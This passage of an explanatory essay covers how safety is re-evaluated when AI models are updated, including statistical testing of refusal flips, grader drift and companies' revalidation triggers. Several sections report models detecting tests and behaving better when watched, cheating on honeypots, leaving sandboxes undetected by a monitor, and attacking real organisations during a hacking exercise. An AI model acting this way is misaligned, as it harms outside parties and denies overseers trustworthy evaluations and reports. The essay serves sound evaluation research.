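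It helps to calculate beforehand how likely a good version is to pass. If the two versions were equally safe and 1.5 per cent of requests flipped, a test with 1,000 requests would pass the new version about 83 per cent of the time. If the new version were worse by 0.5 points, which is within the margin, it would pass only about 36 per cent of the time. A developer who considers that unfair can use a larger test, which would pass such a version more often.

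Evaluators have to choose the margin by judging harm, because statistics cannot determine it. A margin of one percentage point would allow a model's compliance rate to rise from 2 to 3 per cent of requests, a 50 per cent increase. For help with biological weapons, an evaluator might accept a margin of no more than 0.1 points. With the same rate of flips, a test would then need about 93,000 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of passing an equally safe version.

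A model could also pass by refusing almost everything, so the evaluator needs to test it on harmless requests too, with a separate margin. The wrapper's developers accepted an update only if unsafe behaviour did not rise, refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 2 points, and at least one of the two improved. But they compared the observed rates without allowing for chance, and once rejected an update because the number of harmful answers rose from 4 to 5.

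### How many answers change in real updates

Research on flips began with image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the idea to language tasks and found negative flips even after very slight changes in training. For larger language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reported that negative flip rates exceeded 60 per cent in some updates and were higher when the overall gain was small. It also presented a trained adapter, a small component added to the model, that reduced the flips while keeping most of the gains.

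More recently, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured flips between successive public releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the change in the overall score in percentage points, followed by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the other two benchmarks consist of mathematics problems.

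| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +7.5; 5.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +23.6; 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +1.8; 55.2% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +19.6; 6.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +32.0; 17.7% |

For example, Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, but it wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. Those 365 errors are 29.3 per cent of the questions Qwen 2.5 got right, but 12.2 per cent of all 3,000 questions. *Positive-Congruent Training* defined the rate as a share of all questions.

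The MMLU-Pro figures probably overstate how much the models' knowledge changed. Sheng and Lu made the models answer these questions without reasoning first, and ran each question once. Many of the flips may have occurred on questions where both versions were close to guessing. Flip rates were mostly much lower on GSM8K, where the models worked through each problem. None of these benchmarks measures safety, so the table cannot show how often refusals flip when a company updates a frontier model.

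Cacioli collected ten answers per question, which gives a better idea of how much of the change is noise. On 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, with 11.0 per cent of questions reliably better and 10.3 per cent reliably worse. The study's check against chance is hard to interpret for this pair, because it uses 321 and 270 changed questions, whereas those percentages imply 220 and 206. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than chance could produce, based on shuffling the version labels. The size of the changes is more persuasive, with a typical shift among reliably changed questions of five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

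Sheng and Lu found that Llama 3.1 scored 0.6 points lower than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, while Cacioli found that it scored 1.6 points higher. The two studies used different questions and settings. A small change in an overall score can depend on how the tester ran the test.

Sheng and Lu tested whether a developer could predict which answers will flip and send those requests to the old version. They tried several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its token probabilities had moved, but none worked best everywhere. They then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model in three test cases. Only one case showed a clear net gain, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

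Flips can also cluster in one subject. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in law, psychology and economics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law. *CASPER* (2026) therefore recommends tracking regressions by slice, a group of related items that is smaller than the whole test but gives less noisy results than a single item. Suppose 100 of the evaluator's 1,000 requests are in Swahili, and they include seven of the ten dangerous flips and none of the five safe ones. McNemar's test on that slice alone gives a p-value of 0.016, compared with 0.30 for the whole set. If the evaluator has looked at ten slices, one such result is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to write more Swahili requests and test again.

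Companies also see regressions in practical work. *ReCatcher* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing models that write code, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load other code a program needs.

Agents are more expensive to test because each trial is a whole task. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. These costs may be too low, because a standard calculation gives about 100 runs if the old version's success rate is already known to be 90 per cent, but more than 200 runs of each version if the tester has to measure both rates.

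The framework includes ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. Sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78 per cent in the framework's three scenarios. Another method compares a fingerprint of each run, such as which tools the agent used and how long it reasoned. It detected 86 per cent of changes in an experiment where comparing pass-or-fail results detected none. A changed fingerprint is only a reason to investigate safety further, since an agent's behaviour can change without becoming more dangerous.

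### Failures too rare to see

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Suppose the new version refuses all 1,000 test requests. If its compliance rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when r is about 0.3 per cent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If a million people each sent one such request, up to about 3,000 might still succeed. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 requests with no failures.

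Collecting several answers to each request does not solve this, because answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Five answers to each of 1,000 requests make 5,000 answers, but the extra 4,000 add little information about requests outside the set. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. Attackers look for requests that work, so a bound calculated from ordinary requests is too optimistic for attacks.

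Evaluators are more likely to notice a weakened safeguard if they test with harder requests, such as strong attacks that succeed against the old version 20 per cent of the time, than with requests it almost always refuses. The drawback is that harder requests don't directly estimate the compliance rate in ordinary use. Abbas and colleagues add that evaluators should report failures by severity, because a small average loss can be concentrated in rare and serious cases.

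### Many updates in a row

A testing rule that is reliable for one update can be unreliable over a series. Suppose a developer tests twenty harmless updates, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In a non-inferiority test, the 5 per cent error is more serious because it means approving a version that is worse by the full margin. If all twenty updates were that bad, the chance of approving at least one would also be about 64 per cent.

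The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent among the tests. With twenty tests, each gets 0.25 per cent, and the upper bound in the example rises from 1.1 to about 1.6 points. This makes a non-inferiority test safer, because each version needs stronger evidence to pass. The same correction would make real harm easier to miss in a test that raises an alarm only when it finds statistically significant harm.

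Reusing the same test set causes a further problem, because the developer learns something about the set from each result. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by telling the developer only whether each update passed. The developer's next update can still depend on all the earlier verdicts, so a series of twenty updates has more than a million possible tests. A Bonferroni correction over all of them would make approval nearly impossible. The team, which included four researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, instead passed the error allowance of each approved update on to later ones. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good updates while keeping the error rate under control.

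Their approach conflicts with the advice to inspect every flip, since a developer who reads the flipped requests can train the next version on them. An evaluator can keep two sets of requests, one that the developer may study and another for which the developer sees only the verdict. It also helps to use a fresh set for each update alongside the permanent one, as Abbas and colleagues recommend.

Small losses can add up even if every verdict is correct. If each of ten updates makes the model 1 point worse and is compared only with the version before it, all ten are within the margin, but a model that started by complying with 2 per cent of harmful requests could end at 12 per cent. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a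 5-point margin. Each new version lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, in alternation, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with its predecessor consistently let both decline.

Comparing new versions only with the original was not enough either. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing them only with the original let the software lose most of its gains, because a much worse version could still be about as good as the original. Policies that compared each new version with every previously approved version prevented the steady decline seen in the first simulation.

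For a language model, a practical compromise is to compare each version with both its predecessor and a fixed baseline, and to replace the baseline with a newer version only when that version has proved safer. In the example, the evaluator might allow a version to be up to 1 point worse than its predecessor and up to 1.5 points worse than the baseline, however many updates separate them. The developer would have to keep the baseline version working, which Cybergenetics did not do with the early versions of its DNA software.

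An evaluator cannot rely on the old version's past results alone, because the requests that matter change as attackers invent new methods. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the standard ways of controlling errors over many updates assume the data keep the same distribution throughout. When new kinds of attack appear, the evaluator has to run them on both the old version and the new one.

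### Proof instead of testing

A different approach is to prove, before making an update, that it cannot reduce a score below a chosen minimum. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this by finding a safe region around a model's current weights. The region is usually a box, with a lowest and highest permitted value for each weight. The method has three steps:

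1. Calculate the lowest and highest outputs that any setting of the weights inside the box could produce for each test item, and from these the worst possible score.
2. Enlarge the box as far as possible while the worst score stays above the minimum.
3. Train the model on new data, and move any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest permitted value.

For example, if a weight must stay between 0.7 and 1.0 and training moves it to 1.2, the method sets it to 1.0. The guarantee covers every point in the box, so it holds whatever data or training method the developer uses. A company could let customers fine-tune a model inside the box without testing each result.

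The certificate covers only the score that the developer chose, which in these experiments was accuracy on an earlier task. That score comes from a finite sample, so the proof still requires test data. With 1,000 items, a standard inequality that the researchers use lowers the guaranteed score by about 3.9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Cutting that reduction to 1 point would take about 15,000 items.

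The models were also far simpler than a chatbot. One was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For photographs, the team certified only the final part of a larger network. In the language experiments, they certified a single layer that used the fixed output of a commercial language model to sort text into categories, such as hateful or not hateful. They did not certify the language model itself or any text it writes.

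The certificate added a moderate amount of training time at this scale. Training on two digit-recognition tasks took about 43 seconds with the certificate and 16 seconds without. For larger models, the main obstacle is that the calculated range of outputs becomes wider than the true range as networks get deeper and wider. The box then has to shrink to keep its guarantee, until the early layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the method can in principle apply to a model of any size, but a box that permits almost no change would be useless to a developer. The certificate also applies only to changes in the weights, so it would not have covered the edit to Grok's system prompt or the requests that Anthropic's router sent to the wrong servers.

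## Does the same test measure the same thing on the next version?

Comparing two versions on the same requests assumes that the test measures the same thing on both. For DNA software this is mostly a safe assumption. Laboratory-prepared mixtures and crime scene samples go through the same instrument, and the program cannot distinguish between them. Matthews and colleagues could therefore run New York's old validation mixtures through FST years later and still learn something.

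A language model may be able to tell from a test's text that it is being tested. It may also have seen the questions in training, or score so high or so low that the test no longer distinguishes one version from the next. Evaluators also often replace the AI grader or the agent software between versions. Any of these can change a score, or keep it from changing, for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Models that recognise a test

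Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It undermines a safety test if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

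In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A model can wonder whether it is being tested without deciding that it is or behaving differently. The article doesn't explain how AISI identified the runs, and it gives no comparable figure for an earlier Claude model. The 96 per cent is good evidence that such thoughts were common in that test, but not that an update made them more common.

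The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often its reasoning mentions a test. This misses any suspicion the model leaves out of its reasoning, and how much it leaves out may vary from test to test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

Other researchers look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones. This means that, given one random prompt of each kind, it would identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe can succeed just because test prompts have a different style, so a good score does not establish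 that the model uses the distinction.

Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 also tries to capture whether the model acts on its awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools, which translate internal activity into something readable, reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. These figures come from the system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint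 is fair, because the scores measure how often awareness affected a choice, not whether the choice became safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does acknowledge as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Raising and lowering awareness

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task built to offer a tempting way to cheat. The experiment added one sentence at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The table gives the share of attempts in which each version took the shortcut:

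| Version | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to the old version and a large difference to the new one. From the old version to the new, cheating fell by 23 percentage points without the sentence and by 46 with it, so an evaluator whose test was obviously a test would have credited the update with twice as much improvement.

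The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It used a single environment, and the added sentence may have worked partly as a hint that honesty would count. Still, a control task supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated on this ordinary benchmark task, which happened to have exploitable flaws.

Evaluators can also try to make a model less aware that it is being tested. In white-box steering, they find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, suppress it while the model works, and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, cites the use of steering on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal activity. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. According to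 the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a 2025 finding was that this training substantially reduced scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer would not approve of), but part of the improvement reflected awareness of the test.

Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that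 the targets were simulated cannot fully explain its behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation, which is sensible because a model can be wrong about its situation.

### Why did Mythos 5.2 leave its sandbox less often?

Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder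 to predict.

At least three explanations fit these results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training weakened the tendency | Mythos 5.2 stays near 3 per cent even when it suspects nothing |
| Mythos 5.2 holds back when it suspects a test | Its rate rises sharply when it suspects nothing |
| Mythos 5 took liberties because it thought nothing was real | Its rate falls well below 39 per cent when it has clear evidence that the credentials are real |

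The overall rate cannot separate the first two. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios, borrowing the figure from AISI's different test. Suppose also that in the other 4 per cent it left the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 did overall, 39 per cent of the time. Those scenarios would add only about 1.6 points to the total. A rate of 1.6 per cent in the suspicious scenarios would supply the rest:

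0.04 × 39% + 0.96 × 1.6% ≈ 3.1%

On these assumptions, the whole fall could have happened without any improvement in the scenarios that the model took to be real.

Some evidence favours the training explanation. Opus 5.5's rate, 3.3 per cent, was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, although Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and scored lower on Anthropic's internal measure of awareness. If awareness were the main cause, we would expect a larger gap between the two models. The honeypot experiment favours the awareness explanation. It is relevant here because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even in that experiment, cheating fell from 57 to 34 per cent without the added sentence. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nothing published so far allows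 a good estimate of how much each contributed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A steering experiment could distinguish between training and awareness as explanations. Anthropic would run Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on the same scenarios, first normally and then with awareness suppressed, and check that the suppression had worked. Training would be the better explanation if Mythos 5.2 stayed near 3 per cent with awareness suppressed, and awareness would be if it rose towards 39 per cent. Because steering can also disrupt a model in general, the testers would need a control run, steering with an unrelated pattern of the same strength. To test the third explanation, they would give Mythos 5 evidence that the credentials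 belonged to a real person, while keeping the credentials fake.

AISI's own sandbox tests measured whether models could get out unnoticed, while Anthropic counted how often they went outside. A model can become better at escaping and less inclined to do it, so the two sets of results are compatible even though they seem to contradict each other. When AISI had models try to break out of its weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64 per cent of the total, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. If a later version refused different tasks, the success rate could change even if the model's skill did not.

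### Leaked questions and scores at the limit

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test. A developer may accidentally include published test questions, along with web pages that discuss the answers. The model can then score well on a knowledge test from memory, or it may learn to refuse the well-known requests in a safety test while still complying with similar ones.

Suppose an evaluator uses 1,000 attack requests, of which 400 have been published. The old version complies with 10 per cent of both the published and the unpublished requests. The new version complies with 2 per cent of the published requests and 13 per cent of the unpublished ones, or 8 + 78 = 86 in all. The overall rate has fallen from 10 to 8.6 per cent, but the model has become less safe on the requests it could not have memorised. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the problem, provided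 they were about equally difficult to begin with.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure much improvement. In Anthropic's test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. The gap is only 8.3 points, but Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 missed about 340. The next version can score at most 10.4 points higher than Mythos 5.2, however capable it is. Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to show that a model is not yet dangerous, because once every version passes easily, the test cannot show how far the latest one's abilities extend beyond it.

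Scores can also cluster at the bottom of the scale. Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0 per cent of the time in almost every environment of the benchmark that peralice was helping to develop. Those environments could still detect if a later version cheated more, but not if it cheated less.

AISI used a scale with no fixed ceiling to measure what models can work out without writing down their reasoning. It rated each mathematics problem by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed about 6. Evaluators can extend the scale as long as they find harder problems, but the times are only estimates, and someone has to produce one for every new problem.

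### Changes in the grader and the test software

Most large safety tests use another AI model to decide which answers are harmful. If the evaluator calls that grader by an alias, the grader can change without anyone choosing to replace it. Even a small change matters when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers and 980 safe ones. The old grader catches 18 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 safe ones, so the reported rate is 2.3 per cent. If a new grader catches the same 18 but wrongly flags 15 safe ones, the reported rate is 3.3 per cent. That is a rise of one percentage point, the entire margin in the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, even though the model hasn't changed.

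Agent software, often called scaffolding, gives a model tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a failure. AISI's first trends report identified scaffolding as a key factor in advancing what AI systems can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. An evaluator who upgrades the scaffolding and the model together cannot tell which improved the score. Running the old model in the new scaffolding separates the two effects, but the comparison is not always fair, because scaffolding designed around one version may limit another's performance.

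The test environment can also change for good reasons. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any model tested under the new rules would have fewer opportunities to harm outsiders. If a later Claude model took no unsanctioned action in 43 runs, that result could not be compared directly with the 9 runs for Mythos 5.

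### Keeping a test comparable, and what it costs

Keeping the questions private and replacing some of them regularly is the most direct protection against contamination. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private test for badly written questions. The test also isn't fully private if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. New questions take time to write, and they may be easier or harder than the ones they replace.

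The evaluator can check whether the difficulty has changed by running the old version on the new questions. Suppose that the old version complied with 6 per cent of the old set and 12 per cent of the new set, while the new version complies with 9 per cent of the new set. The new questions are harder and the new version is safer, although comparing only the 6 and 9 per cent figures would suggest a decline in safety. The method also works after a change of scaffolding. It roughly doubles the amount of testing and requires the developer to keep the old version available. It does not correct for evaluation awareness if only the new version recognises the test.

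More realistic tests can reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experience, simulated tools need realistic responses and data because inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model. Evaluators can also build cases from real use, for example by removing personal details from a recorded session and letting the new version continue from the middle. This raises privacy problems, and dangerous situations are rare in ordinary sessions. Once the new version acts differently from the old one, the recording no longer contains the tool's replies, so the evaluator still has to simulate them.

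Realism can also be dangerous. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the model used that access against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and an evaluation partner's mistake then connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic cited its increased uncertainty after such incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low for Mythos 5.1. A realistic simulation with no outside connection is much safer, but it costs more to build and the model may still recognise that it is a simulation.

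Freezing the grader (using one snapshot with fixed instructions) keeps changes in the grader from affecting the comparison. A grader with open weights is the safest choice, since no provider can retire it. But a frozen grader can still become less accurate, because each new model writes differently. In the honeypot research, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong to mark some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. A closer look showed that the graders were right and that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A less capable grader might have accepted the description. Evaluators therefore need people to check a sample of answers from every version, including answers that the grader passed as safe. If the checks show that the grader has become unreliable, the evaluator can replace it and rescore both versions' stored answers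 with the new one.

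## Which changes to an AI model should require a new evaluation?

A careful comparison of two model versions takes thousands of requests and often a second run of the old version, so no developer can repeat it after every edit to a system prompt. Developers need a revalidation trigger, a rule for deciding which changes justify a new evaluation. The rules for DNA software divide revisions into major and minor, so the laboratory has to predict what a change will do. AI companies first used measurable triggers, mainly training compute and elapsed time. Their later policies rely much more on the companies' own judgement of whether a model has become more capable.

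### How the companies' triggers have changed

The early policies used effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the computation, using a method twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

| Company | Trigger in its first policy | Trigger in a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: four times the effective compute, or three months | July 2026: a report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model |
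| OpenAI | 2023: twice the effective compute | April 2025: any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not cover |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | April 2026: a new model's first external release, and later versions if their new abilities undermine the case for accepting the risk |

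Unlike a fixed schedule, a compute trigger fires more often when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a trigger set at a fourfold increase would fire about every seven and a half months. If progress doubled, which in the policy's terms means 81-fold growth in a year, it would fire about every four months. But a compute trigger can miss changes that use little or no training compute, such as giving a model a web browser or letting it reason for longer.

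Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has no compute trigger. The company publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, independently of releases, and they cover all its public models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed.

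The clause on internal use has become more important. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. If only public release triggers a new evaluation, a model that only Anthropic's staff use does not require one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Smaller updates are covered if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This condition is circular in the same way as the rule for DNA software, because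 someone has to measure the capability to find out whether the increase is unexpected. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The framework makes an exception for models that OpenAI has distilled (trained to imitate a larger model), fine-tuned or quantised (stored at lower numerical precision). If the original model fell below the "High" capability threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. The exception is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a compressed copy rarely contains more of it than the original. It is less reasonable for fine-tuning, which can give a model new capabilities, although the exception no longer applies if there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

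Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company makes a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it passes a two-part test:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
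2. Google DeepMind believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To apply the first part, the company checks various versions as they finish post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It considers each version's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add some automated tests for dangerous abilities. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains can still lead to a new full assessment.

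Other developers' rules vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia have safety policies but are not among the nine.

### Two triggers that fired in 2026

OpenAI ran more evaluations of its model Astra after an early assessment that its capabilities might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and concluded that they did, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

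OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework at the same time, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

Anthropic's case is stranger because no particular model triggered its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. In a November 10 securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company determined that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected progress.

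Acting on a forecast is cautious and gives a company time to prepare, but it is harder to tell what the company must then do. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits important information. It is unclear whether a finding about future models triggers this requirement.

### Changes that capability triggers miss

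OpenAI last revised its framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that the update made the model better at biology, hacking or AI research, the three areas the framework tracks, so a new assessment would not have been required. The framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is partly why it does not cover flattery.

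The same gap exists for the worst risks, though. Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on refusals, filters and monitoring, and further training can weaken the refusals without adding any ability. Qi and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions. Repeating OpenAI's capability tests would not reveal such a loss, because the company runs them on a version that almost never refuses, to measure what a determined attacker could extract. That is the right way to measure ability, but it means the safeguards need their own trigger for re-evaluation. OpenAI promises to review them if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but unless it tests them after each update, that evidence may come from users.

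Google DeepMind's two-part test has a similar limit. A version that refuses fewer requests but has no new capabilities does not meet the first condition, so the test does not require a full assessment. The company also monitors its models after release, which may catch the problem later. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the updated framework an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

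If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. A report may describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so a change made just after the first cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months. The policy also calls for a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but sets no test that a change must pass.

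### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system goes on learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Developers can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing future updates early.

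These provisions were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment software, so they may not yet bind many developers.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect first, on August 2, 2025, with the Commission's power to fine providers set to follow a year later. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta refused to sign. Under the Code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a developer files a Model Report with the Commission's AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe this justification has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate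 change to the model, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

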